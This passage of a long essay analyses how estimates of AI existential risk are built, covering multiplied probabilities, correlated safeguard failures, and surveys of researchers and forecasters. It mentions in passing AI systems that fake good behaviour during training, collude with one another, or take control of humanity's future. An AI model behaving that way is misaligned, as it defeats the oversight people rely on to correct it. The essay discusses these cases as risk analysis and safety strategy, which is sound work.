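Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agree with Dung in principle and are willing to add a fifth story about a world with many AIs. They also give a reason why such a world might be safer. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 30 percent of superintelligent systems are aligned. If there is only one system, humanity has a 30 percent chance of survival. If there are many and they bargain peacefully, the aligned ones might secure 30 percent of the world's resources, and humanity would survive with a smaller share. But the systems might fight instead of bargaining, the aligned ones might be weaker than the others, and one hostile system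 might be enough to kill everyone.

They doubt that the four stories miss much, and compare the problem to guessing whether a friend will come to a party. You list the obvious reasons the friend might stay away, such as illness, a better party or trouble with the babysitter, and estimate the chance of each. Because you may have missed a reason, your estimate of the chance that the friend will come is only an upper bound. But it would be odd if the friend stayed away for a reason not on your list.

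The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds. We know the list of reasons for missing a party is nearly complete because we have all seen many people miss parties and heard their excuses, but nobody has seen a species survive the arrival of superintelligence. The multipolar story is some evidence that the list of ways to survive was incomplete, although the original paper briefly mentioned it as a special case of oversight.

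### How a longer list inflates the total

The multiple-stage fallacy has an opposite. Someone who lists many separate routes and slightly overestimates the chance of each will get a total that is too high. For example, they might give each route a 5 percent chance because that feels suitably small for something they cannot rule out, when the real chance is 1 percent.

| Number of independent routes | Total at 1% each | Total at 5% each |
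|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% |

Adding routes cannot lower the total probability, so a person who wants a high answer can keep thinking of more. Splitting one route into several versions also raises the total if each version gets a probability that would have suited the whole. Someone who would have given "a bioweapon made by a small group" 5 percent could easily give 5 percent each to a bioweapon made by a terrorist, one made by a cult and one made by a lone student.

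People seldom do this sum explicitly. More often they call the case for danger disjunctive, mention a few scenarios and let the audience conclude that the total must be large. This hides the individual probabilities, so a sceptic cannot tell which to question.

Psychologists have found the same tendency in ordinary judgments. In a 1994 paper, *Support Theory*, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler report asking Stanford students about causes of death in the United States. One group gave an average estimate of 58 percent for the chance that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes. Another group judged the same category in parts, giving 22 percent to heart disease, 18 percent to cancer and 33 percent to other natural causes, a total of 73 percent. Tversky and Koehler call splitting a category this way "unpacking". Naming the parts reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes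 each one easier to imagine.

Leaving parts out has the opposite effect, because people tend to give too little weight to whatever a list does not name. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. When the researchers removed some of the main causes, people should have moved all of those causes' probability to the category for other problems, but they moved only a small part of it. This supports Dung's doubts about catch-all stories.

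The effect does not show which estimate is right. Somebody whose p(doom) rises from 5 to 15 percent after reading Critch and Tsimerman's five stories may have learned about real dangers, or may just find disaster easier to picture. Asking which routes were new to them would help. A route they had already allowed for in their 5 percent gives them no reason to raise the figure, however vivid the story.

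Unpacking can also inflate estimates of survival, because four named ways of being saved are easier to imagine than survival in general. A person can check for this by listing both sides. Someone might find it natural to give each of five independent routes to destruction a 10 percent chance, and equally natural to give each of the four survival stories an independent 50 percent chance. The first list implies a 41 percent chance of destruction and the second implies 6.25 percent, so at least one of them must contain probabilities that this person should not accept.

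## How shared assumptions change the total

In Bar-Hillel's experiment with marbles, every draw had a 90 percent chance of being red whatever had come before, so the chance of seven reds in a row was 48 percent. If instead all the marbles in the bag were the same colour, with a 90 percent chance that the colour was red, each draw by itself would still have a 90 percent chance of being red. But the chance of seven reds would also be 90 percent, because every marble drawn would match the first.

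The probabilities of separate steps therefore do not determine the probability that every step holds, but they do limit it. Let p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub>, … p<sub>n</sub> be the probabilities of n events, each taken by itself. However the events depend on one another:

- The chance that all of them happen is at most the smallest of the p's.
- It is at least p<sub>1</sub> + … + p<sub>n</sub> − (n − 1), or zero if that is negative.
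- The chance that at least one happens is at least the largest of the p's.
- It is at most their sum, or 1 if the sum is greater than 1.

If each of seven draws has a 90 percent chance of being red, the chance that all are red must be between 30 and 90 percent, so the chance of at least one other colour is between 10 and 70 percent.

When the probabilities are small, dependence can change the total much less in disjunctive arguments than in conjunctive ones. If each of five routes to disaster has a 1 percent chance, the chance of at least one is between 1 and 5 percent, so a mistake about dependence cannot change the answer by more than a factor of five. If each of five safeguards has a 1 percent chance of failing, the chance that all five fail is one in ten billion if they are independent, but 1 percent if they always fail together, which is a hundred million times greater. The claim that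 several safeguards together are almost certain to work therefore depends heavily on their being independent.

### Two views about four safeguards

Suppose a dangerous AI system will cause a catastrophe only if four safeguards all fail. Ana gives a 50 percent probability to each of two views. On the hopeful view, systems like this are fairly easy to control, and each safeguard has a 10 percent chance of failing. On the grim view, they are very hard to control, and each safeguard has a 90 percent chance of failing. Within each view, the failures are independent.

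On average, each safeguard has a 50 percent chance of failing, and 0.5<sup>4</sup> is 6.25 percent. But 50 percent isn't the right figure on either view. Ana should work out the total for each view and then take the average:

0.5 × 0.1<sup>4</sup> + 0.5 × 0.9<sup>4</sup> = 0.00005 + 0.32805 = 32.8 percent.

The true figure is more than five times the product of the averages, because each failure is evidence for the grim view and so makes the next failure more likely.

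| Safeguards that have already failed | Probability of the grim view | Chance that the next one fails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| One | 90% | 82% |
| Two | 98.8% | 89% |
| Three | 99.9% | 90% |

Multiplying the last column gives 0.50 × 0.82 × 0.89 × 0.90 = 0.328, the same answer as before. So the chain rule works here as long as Ana uses the conditional figures instead of writing 50 percent four times.

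Cappelen and colleagues' moderate optimist, who gave each of the four survival stories a 50 percent chance, also arrived at a risk of 6.25 percent. If that person is really undecided in the way Ana is, the stories should get 50, 18, 11 and 10 percent, and the risk is about a third.

Now read the same numbers as four routes to disaster, any one of which is enough. If the routes were independent, with a 50 percent chance each, the chance of at least one would be 93.8 percent. On Ana's two views it is

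1 − (0.5 × 0.9<sup>4</sup> + 0.5 × 0.1<sup>4</sup>) = 67.2 percent.

On average, two of the four routes lead to disaster with or without the shared doubt. The shared doubt makes it more likely that all four do or that none does. This positive dependence raises the probability of a conjunction (all four routes lead to disaster) and lowers that of a disjunction (at least one does).

Negative dependence makes two protections less likely to fail together than multiplying their separate chances of failure would suggest. In Cappelen and colleagues' story about a safety device, the device saves a city and nobody bans further development. If the device had failed, a ban would have been more likely.

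Shared doubts also change the effect of a sceptical discount. Suppose Ben gives the grim view a probability of only 1 percent, a fiftieth of Ana's. The chance that all four safeguards fail is then 0.67 percent, also about a fiftieth of her figure. If Ben instead multiplied the average chance of failure for each safeguard, 10.8 percent, he would get a total of only 0.014 percent, because he would be counting the same doubt four times. The difference could matter to a decision, since 0.67 percent is above the 0.25 percent threshold at which spending on safety stopped being worthwhile in Jones's model, and 0.014 percent is far below it.

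### Safeguards that fail for the same reason

AI companies increasingly rely on defence in depth, which means using several protections in case some fail. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate its appeal with ten safeguards that each have a 10 percent chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10 percent if the safeguards always fail together, the same as with a single safeguard.

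Dung and Mai then ask which of these cases real alignment techniques resemble. They consider seven techniques and judge which of seven possible failure conditions threaten each one. Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already train AI: rewarding a system for answers that people rate highly, using another AI to do the rating, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger system. These three share almost all their weaknesses. For example, all of them could fail if a system learns early in training to fake good behaviour, or if judging an answer is about as hard as producing it.

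The most common weakness, shared by six of the seven techniques, is that a system may behave well in training and badly in situations that training did not cover. The exception is Scientist AI, Bengio's proposal for a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals. Its main drawback is that it would probably be less capable than its competitors.

Dung and Mai see promise in combining two of the more affordable techniques, which have mostly different weaknesses. In one, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In the other, researchers find and alter the patterns inside a system that correspond to traits such as dishonesty. But both techniques can fail in unfamiliar situations.

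A technique can be worth adding even if it is less reliable than the alternatives. Suppose the existing safeguard fails 10 percent of the time. Adding a second one that fails 5 percent of the time, but only when the first has also failed, leaves a 5 percent chance of disaster. Adding one that fails 20 percent of the time, but independently of the first, leaves a 2 percent chance.

Dung and Mai call their analysis a first attempt, and some of the judgments are shaky. In their table, they mark a technique called iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion between AI systems, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. They also do not estimate how likely any of the seven conditions is. This matters because two techniques that share a weakness are still nearly independent if the condition that would defeat them almost never arises.

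Protections outside the AI system can fail together too. Sienicki and Sienicki write that several layers of protection may share infrastructure, institutions, information, models and technical assumptions. If a company has one AI system check another's work and a manager approve it based on the checker's report, a single mistake by the checker can defeat both safeguards. Sienicki and Sienicki add that recovering from a disaster may require the same resources as preventing one, so a society that has failed at prevention may have less left for recovery.

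### What the steps of a risk estimate share

No standard method exists for calculating p(doom). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the published figures as personal judgments about things like how soon advanced AI will arrive, how difficult alignment is and how capable governance will be. The same few judgments influence several steps in each of the estimates discussed so far.

| Shared question | Carlsmith's premises | Survival stories | *The Economics of p(doom)* |
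|---|---|---|---|
| How hard is alignment? | Safe systems are much harder to build; deployed systems seek power | Alignment, oversight | Goals bad from the start; goals go wrong later |
| How fast do capabilities grow? | Such systems become possible; the damage spreads | Technical plateau, oversight | Arrival, takeover |
| How competently do institutions respond? | Dangerous systems get deployed; nobody contains the damage | Ban, oversight | Takeover |

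Carlsmith's conditional figures already allow for this dependence, but a forecaster who overlooks the condition can get a very different total.

The superforecasters' medians were 25 percent for premise 4, that AI systems seeking power do a trillion dollars of damage, and 5 percent for premise 5, that this goes on to disempower humanity. A forecaster could reach the same figures by thinking there is an 80 percent chance that institutions are competent. If they are, premise 4 has a 10 percent chance and premise 5 has a 1 percent chance. If they are not, the chances are 85 and 21 percent. The weighted averages are 25 and 5 percent, and multiplying them gives 1.25 percent. But a trillion dollars of damage would be strong evidence of incompetence, raising its probability from 20 to 68 percent. If that damage occurred, premise 5 would therefore have a 14.6 percent chance, so the chance of both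 premises being true is 3.65 percent.

With the superforecasters' other medians unchanged, this would raise the product of all six from 0.2 to 0.6 percent, closer to the 1 percent they gave for the overall risk. I don't know whether any of them made this mistake, and the gap has other possible explanations, but a forecaster could easily make it even when none of their individual estimates looks wrong.

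The same kind of mistake can make the total too high in *The Economics of p(doom)*. The paper's first scenario sets all four probabilities at 50 percent, which gives a p(doom) of 19 percent. Two of the four concern alignment: the chance that an AI has bad goals from the start and the chance that good goals later go wrong. Suppose that both are 10 percent if alignment is easy and 90 percent if it is hard, and that easy and hard are equally likely. Good initial goals are then evidence that alignment is easy, so the chance that they later go wrong is 18 percent instead of 50, and p(doom) falls to about 15 percent.

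Whether the AI has bad goals and whether it takes over might also both depend on how careful its developers are. Carelessness could make both more likely, and doom requires both, so this link would raise the total again.

### Shuffling other people's forecasts

In 2022 Alex Bates, a health economist who posts online as Froolow, argued that people worried about AI had overestimated the risk by neglecting the uncertainty in each step. He entered his essay, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, in a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic funder that offered prizes for arguments that would change its mind. The fund put the chance of catastrophe at 15 percent if somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities.

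Bates surveyed readers of three websites where people often discuss AI risk. Forty-two replied, and 14 of them described themselves as at least marginally expert. His questions followed Carlsmith's premises, except that he assumed somebody would build AGI, set no deadline, and added a step to exclude catastrophes that people deliberately use AGI to cause.

| Step, supposing that those above it hold | Average answer |
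|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build AGI and use it | 97.2% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| AGI gains the means to do a lot of damage | 85.1% |
| This grows until humanity is permanently disempowered | 57.0% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

The averages multiply to 18.7 percent, fairly close to the 23.2 percent that respondents gave when Bates asked them directly for the overall risk. Up to this point, the results would not have surprised the Future Fund.

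Bates then borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used in 2018 to study why we see no signs of alien civilisations. A computer picked one respondent's answer to the first question at random, another respondent's answer to the second, and so on, then multiplied the six answers together. It repeated this 5,000 times. Slightly more than half the results were below 3 percent, and about 5 percent of them were 50 percent or higher. Bates concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is under 3 percent, and gave 1.6 percent as his best single estimate.

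The results bunch at the low end because one low answer makes the product low, and no high answer can make up for it. If five steps have brought the total down to 1 percent, complete certainty about the sixth leaves it at 1 percent. Bates compares this to a knockout tournament, in which even the best team often fails to win because a single defeat eliminates it.

The method treats the six answers as independent, but somebody who is optimistic about one step may be optimistic about others, and some of this is visible in Bates's own data. Ten of the 42 respondents, or 24 percent, gave at least one answer below 10 percent, and those ten gave 19 such answers between them. If the computer picks each answer separately, at least 37 percent of the combinations will contain an answer below 10 percent, because low answers that came from the same person are spread across different combinations.

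A commenter illustrated the problem with two forecasters. Aida gives every step a 10 percent chance, so her total is one in a million. Bjorn gives every step 99 percent, so his total is 94 percent. If we think each is equally likely to be right, the risk is 47 percent. If we instead shuffle their answers, we assume that Aida may be right about some steps and Bjorn about the others, and the average result is 2.6 percent.

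Bates acknowledged that this was the strongest objection to his essay. He answered that the correlations in his survey were modest, and that merging the steps most likely to depend on one another still left many low results. He also admitted that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters".

### Which average to act on

The other dispute is about Bates's use of the geometric mean of odds to turn 5,000 results into one number. To calculate it, we convert each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), multiply the n odds together, take the nth root and convert the result back into a probability. For probabilities of 1 percent and 50 percent, the odds are 0.0101 and 1, and the square root of their product is 0.1005, which converts back to 9.1 percent. The ordinary average is 25.5 percent.

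Bates later gave commenters enough figures to separate the effect of shuffling from the effect of the average.

| | Ordinary average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Aida and Bjorn, each person's answers kept together | 47% | 0.4% |
| Aida and Bjorn, answers shuffled | 2.6% | 0.1% |
| Bates's survey, each person's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Bates's survey, answers shuffled | 9.7% | 1.6% |

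In the survey, shuffling cuts the ordinary average by almost half, while switching to a geometric mean divides the result by six or seven. The geometric mean therefore lowers the headline figure much more than the shuffling does. A policy with a break-even probability of 5 percent would be worthwhile under both of the survey's ordinary averages but under neither of its geometric means.

Several commenters objected that decisions based on expected value require the ordinary average, and one put the correct headline figure at 9.7 percent. For example, suppose a button pays you $80 if you win and costs you $20 if you lose, and your chance of winning is equally likely to be 1 percent or 49 percent. If many people press buttons like this, a quarter of them will win, and the average gain across everyone will be $5. The geometric mean of odds puts the chance of winning at 9 percent, so someone who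 used that figure would expect to lose $11 on average and would turn down a good bet.

Bates's results contain a similar inconsistency. He reported a 7.6 percent chance that we live in a world where the risk is above 35 percent. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35 = 2.7 percentage points to the overall risk, so the overall risk cannot be 1.6 percent.

The simulation's 5,000 draws show how widely the results vary, but they do not lower the expected risk. When the computer picks the answers independently, the ordinary average of the products should equal the product of the ordinary averages, apart from sampling error. A commenter asked Bates to check this, and he multiplied the six ordinary averages and got 9.74 percent, almost the same as the simulation. His earlier figure of 18.7 percent was higher because he had used the geometric mean of odds for each step before multiplying.

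In his defence, Bates said that he only weakly preferred the geometric mean and that his main point was about the whole range of results, which any average hides. There is also a reasonable case for using the geometric mean to combine forecasts, since one commenter cited two large evaluations in which it did better than the ordinary average. But the same commenter recommended the ordinary average for combining models that cannot all be true, and Bates interprets his results this way when he calls them different worlds we might live in.

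Bates used house fires to explain why the range matters. In his example, houses in a neighbourhood have an average 10 percent chance of catching fire each year. A builder then tells the owners that any house wired by Smith has a 50 percent chance, and the rest have 1 percent. Each owner should find out who wired their house, because those with Smith's wiring should rewire or leave, and the others can stop worrying. He argued that funders should likewise spend more on finding out whether AI is very dangerous or hardly dangerous.

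This is a good argument for research, and it doesn't depend on the 1.6 percent figure. But until you know who wired your house, your chance of a fire this year is 10 percent, even if most houses on the street are safe, and that is the figure to use when deciding whether to buy insurance.

It is also doubtful that the survey measures how likely a low-risk world is. One person might answer "50 percent" because they think the outcome depends on something like a coin toss, and another because they are undecided between a 1 percent risk and a 99 percent risk. Only the second believes that we may live in a low-risk world, but Bates's method treats their answers identically. His finding that slightly more than half of the shuffled combinations of answers multiply to less than 3 percent therefore describes the opinions of 42 people.

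The result was also sensitive to a few of those opinions. When a commenter asked about excluding the most extreme answers, Bates removed the highest and lowest 10 percent for each step, and the geometric mean rose from 1.6 percent to about 7 percent.

### Negating the assumption

When several steps in an argument share an assumption, changing one number at a time is too easy a test of robustness, because the other numbers still depend on that assumption. A better test is to suppose the assumption is false and recalculate every number that depends on it.

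Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the reasoning behind such a test. When an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result is really the probability on the supposition that the expert's argument is sound. If A is the claim that it is sound, then

P(disaster) = P(A) × P(disaster, given A) + P(not A) × P(disaster, given not A).

If the first term is tiny, the second may account for nearly all the risk. The ten safeguards in the earlier example had a one in ten billion chance of failing together, assuming they were independent. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that they are not independent and would always fail together, 10 percent of the time. The total risk is then about one in ten thousand, a million times the original figure. Making each safeguard ten times more reliable would reduce the risk much less than it appears to, unless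 it also reduced the chance of their failing together.

We can find shared assumptions by asking what discovery would most change the probability of each step and looking for answers that recur. The strong optimist in *AI Survival Stories* gives each of the four stories a 90 percent chance and puts the risk at 0.01 percent. Learning that governments and companies routinely ignore warnings would make three of the four less likely, because a ban, careful alignment work and reliable oversight all depend on people responding to danger.

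Suppose that if people ignore warnings, each of those three has a 30 percent chance of saving humanity, while the technical plateau stays at 90 percent. The risk is then 0.1 × 0.7<sup>3</sup> = 3.4 percent. An optimist who sees a 10 percent chance that people ignore warnings, and keeps the original figures otherwise, should put the overall risk at about 0.35 percent, or 35 times the original estimate.

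The same test can weaken an argument for caution. An argument that describes five routes to disaster easily survives the loss of one. But if every route requires people to give AI broad control without adequate checks, and people never do, the risk from all five is zero.

The negation has to be specific enough to use in a calculation. "Institutions are not competent" could mean that they react a year late or that they never react, which would give different totals. Someone running the test should state which meaning they are using and try more than one. The answers will still be guesses, but the test shows which guess the conclusion depends on.

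A shared assumption can affect both the size of a risk and the chance that a proposed action works, so both need to be recalculated when the assumption changes. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 4 percent if institutions are competent and 36 percent if they are not, and the two cases are equally likely. A treaty would remove 60 percent of the risk in the first case but only 10 percent in the second, because incompetent institutions would enforce it badly. The average risk is 20 percent and the average reduction is 35 percent, so multiplying the averages gives a benefit of 7 percentage points. Calculating each case separately gives reductions of 2.4 and 3.6 points, an average of 3. If the treaty had to reduce the risk by 3.5 points to be worthwhile, it would pass the first calculation with a safety margin of 2 but fail the second.

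## Where the percentages come from

The calculations so far have all started from a percentage that somebody supplied. Whether "only 1 percent" is a cautious figure depends on what the listener already believes. Someone who thinks the risk is 5 percent can accept it easily, but someone who thinks the risk is 0.1 percent would have to raise their estimate tenfold. The figure sounds cautious because 1 is the smallest whole percentage above zero. To tell whether it is cautious or just round, we need to know what people believe when nobody has suggested a number to them, and how reliable those beliefs are.

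### What AI researchers answered

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which went to people who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year. About 15 percent, or 2,778 people, took part. Each answered one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random.

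| What respondents had to estimate | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chance that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes this | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The chance that AI advances cause this within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second row should not be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine, as it did for Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters. People also tend to answer in round numbers, so a few respondents choosing 10 instead of 5 can double the median.

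The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. As with Bates's survey, the choice of average can affect whether a policy passes its threshold.

Critics often suspect that worried researchers were more likely to reply. In the discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Paul Christiano calculates the effect if they were three times as likely to do so. The share of all researchers who put at least a 10 percent chance on extinction or something similar would then be lower than the 40 percent the survey suggests, but still about 20 percent.

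AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives reasons to think that the real bias is smaller. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and about 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had the same median as the whole sample, 5 percent, so campaigners cannot be responsible for that figure. However, these respondents had at most discussed the subject a few times. The 5 percent is good evidence that worry is common among AI researchers, but weaker evidence about the size of the risk.

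The same researchers' other forecasts do not inspire much confidence. When Grace and her colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. When they asked about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. Wording also made a large difference to the answers about tasks. People asked how likely this was by particular years implied a 50 percent chance within 34 years, while people asked when it would reach particular probabilities implied 17 years.

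In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience or training in machine learning, after writing to 1,090. Despite the title, Field reports how far they agreed with various statements and gives no probability of doom. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those shares add up to 120 percent, so if everyone rated both statements, at least a fifth of the respondents agreed with both. The two views are consistent, because a person can think that others exaggerate a risk and still find the remaining risk worth worrying about. Someone making an "even if" argument hopes a sceptic will do the same.

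Field suggests that scepticism may come from not knowing the safety literature. For example, only 21 percent of respondents had a fair knowledge of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Those who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that answer. And people may read about these ideas because they are already worried.

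### Superforecasters against specialists

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was an attempt to get more considered answers. From June to October 2022, 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and the rest specialists in various risks, made forecasts and debated them in teams. The organisers paid for persuasive arguments and for accurate predictions of what other participants would say. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1 percent, that the median specialist put it at 6 percent, and that hardly anyone changed their mind.

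Superforecasters and experts disagreed most about AI. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) list the median estimates of the chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 as 0.38 percent among superforecasters and 3 percent among AI experts. The 95 percent confidence interval for the experts' median runs from 0.49 to 10 percent, so a different group of AI experts could easily have produced a figure several times higher or lower. Individual answers varied far more, from about one in a million to 37 percent, even after excluding seven people who answered zero and the highest and lowest 5 percent of the rest.

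A sceptic could cite the superforecasters' record, as well as the finding, described in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), that participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave much lower estimates of extinction risk from all causes. Among superforecasters, the fifth who were best at predicting others' forecasts put extinction by 2100 at 0.4 percent, and the worst fifth put it at 7 percent. Among the specialists, the figures were 1.1 and 32 percent. People who can predict their opponents' answers may better understand those opponents' arguments. But someone with an unusual view may find it harder to guess what typical participants think, even if that view is correct.

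There are reasons to doubt both groups. About 42 percent of the specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, and the movement has long been concerned about AI. About half of the specialists dropped out, so those who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, as saying he met nobody in the tournament with substantial knowledge of machine learning. He also found that many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was hype.

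Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. These dangers have little in common technically, so the tournament's estimates may partly reflect each person's general tendency to expect disasters.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33 percent. He thought he should give the tournament some weight but could not accept its arguments, and he settled on 20 to 25 percent. He did not calculate this range, which he says was as low as he could intuitively go.

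### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, to find out why they disagreed. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project. Over eight weeks, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The organisers chose participants because they disagreed, and found the worried group through Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism community, so these medians do not represent experts in general.

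The project is more useful for ruling out some explanations of the disagreement. Follow-up surveys found that each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. The two sides also agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive. The sceptics gave a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, and the worried group gave 88 percent.

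They did disagree about how quickly the world would change afterwards. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The two groups gave close estimates, 40 and 30 percent, for a broader set of very bad outcomes within the next thousand years, including AI halving the human population or making people's lives miserable. A sceptic who gives a low figure for 2100 is therefore not necessarily predicting that AI will turn out well.

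The organisers' definition of existential catastrophe also lowered the numbers. It covered extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. It would not cover machines taking permanent control while keeping several billion people alive and fairly prosperous, although the AI Impacts questions about permanent disempowerment probably would.

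Some of the sceptics readily accepted the conclusion of an "even if" argument. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that a 1 percent chance of losing 60 percent of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25 percent chance. But the group's median estimate was about an eighth of 1 percent. Someone can agree that a 1 percent risk would justify drastic action without agreeing that the risk is that high, so whoever makes the argument still has to give them a reason to raise their estimate.

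The highest estimates come from the most selective samples. In February 2026, 59 people at a gathering answered its organisers' questions about existential risk. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent. The survey measures the beliefs of that community, which people are more likely to join if they already share its concerns.

### Toby Ord's estimates

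Many people take their first figure from Toby Ord. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in six, and the chance of one caused by AI at one in ten. In an interview that year, he explained the AI figure as a 50 percent chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, multiplied by a 20 percent chance that humanity then fails to stay in charge of its future. If people were certain to create such an intelligence and the second figure stayed the same, the risk would be 20 percent. Ord warned that his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low.

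A commenter on the tournament's announcement compared his numbers with the superforecasters' medians.

| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe within a century | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% |

Ord's figures should be higher than the superforecasters', because his cover permanent collapse and oppression as well as extinction. (The 5 percent for nuclear war that Shulman and Thornley took from him is the chance of a full-scale war, which he expects humanity to survive.) But his figure is about 26 times the superforecasters' for AI, 330 times for pandemics and less than 1.5 times for nuclear war, so no single discount for exaggeration would turn his figures into theirs. He thinks engineered pandemics are far more dangerous than nuclear war, while the superforecasters think nuclear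 war is more dangerous.

### The same people, asked for odds

The Forecasting Research Institute also put the tournament's questions to 912 college graduates. When asked for a percentage, they gave a median of 2 percent for extinction caused by AI by 2100. In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the researchers showed people ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming a US president (1 in 10 million). They then asked people to complete the phrase "a 1-in-X chance". The median answer was 1 in 30 million.

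The first answer, 2 percent, is 600,000 times the second, 1 in 30 million. With 8 billion people at risk, the first means 160 million expected deaths and the second about 270. In Jones's model, safety spending became worthwhile at a quarter of one percent, which is well below the first answer and far above the second.

The follow-up changed the form of the answer and added the examples at the same time, so the two effects cannot be separated. People tend to give whole numbers on a percentage scale, and someone who means "possible but extremely unlikely" may write 1 or 2 because those are the smallest numbers that come to mind. But someone who has just read about lightning and presidents may feel that an outlandish event belongs at the rare end of the list. Neither answer is a better guide to the risk, because most of these people probably had no definite probability in mind and made one up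 to fit the question.

Grace and colleagues suggest that AI researchers may be less affected because of their quantitative training. They also report that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher figures. If experience with small probabilities were enough to bring estimates down, we would expect those respondents to give lower figures. But the AI experts in the tournament may have been influenced by the background material they received on AI, which listed seven earlier forecasts, four of them exactly 5 percent.

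This is a problem for anyone who treats 1 percent as the lowest figure a reasonable sceptic could hold. It is next to the bottom of a scale from 0 to 100, but on a scale of odds it is 3,000 times as likely as death by lightning in the list of examples. A sceptic who agrees to "call it 1 percent" may do so more because of the scale than because of anything they believe about AI.

### What the first results show

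Thirty-eight of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the average probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
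| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On all the resolved questions together, the superforecasters and the specialists were about equally accurate, so there is little reason to trust the specialists' 3 percent more, even if the superforecasters were wrong about AI. Both groups expected too much from green technology, and the specialists did worse there. They forecast that machines would be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million.

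The institute also compared the accuracy of participants' short-range forecasts with their views about the dangers by 2100, and found correlations that were all close to zero. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Neither formula helps with superintelligence, because the question there is whether a trend will break.

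Short-range results can still test the beliefs behind a long-range figure. If somebody's p(doom) is low because they expect AI to progress slowly, the results in the table are a reason to raise it. The superforecasters as a group have only limited reason to do so, because their median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.38 percent to only 1 percent when the organisers asked them to suppose that AGI would exist by 2070. Most of their optimism was about what would happen after AGI arrived, which benchmark scores don't test.

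Waiting until 2100 would not settle the matter either. Suppose we think it equally likely that the right figure was 3 percent or 0.38 percent, and humanity survives. Survival had a 97 percent chance on the first view and a 99.62 percent chance on the second, so the probability that the second view was right rises from 50 to

0.9962 / (0.9962 + 0.97) = 50.7 percent.

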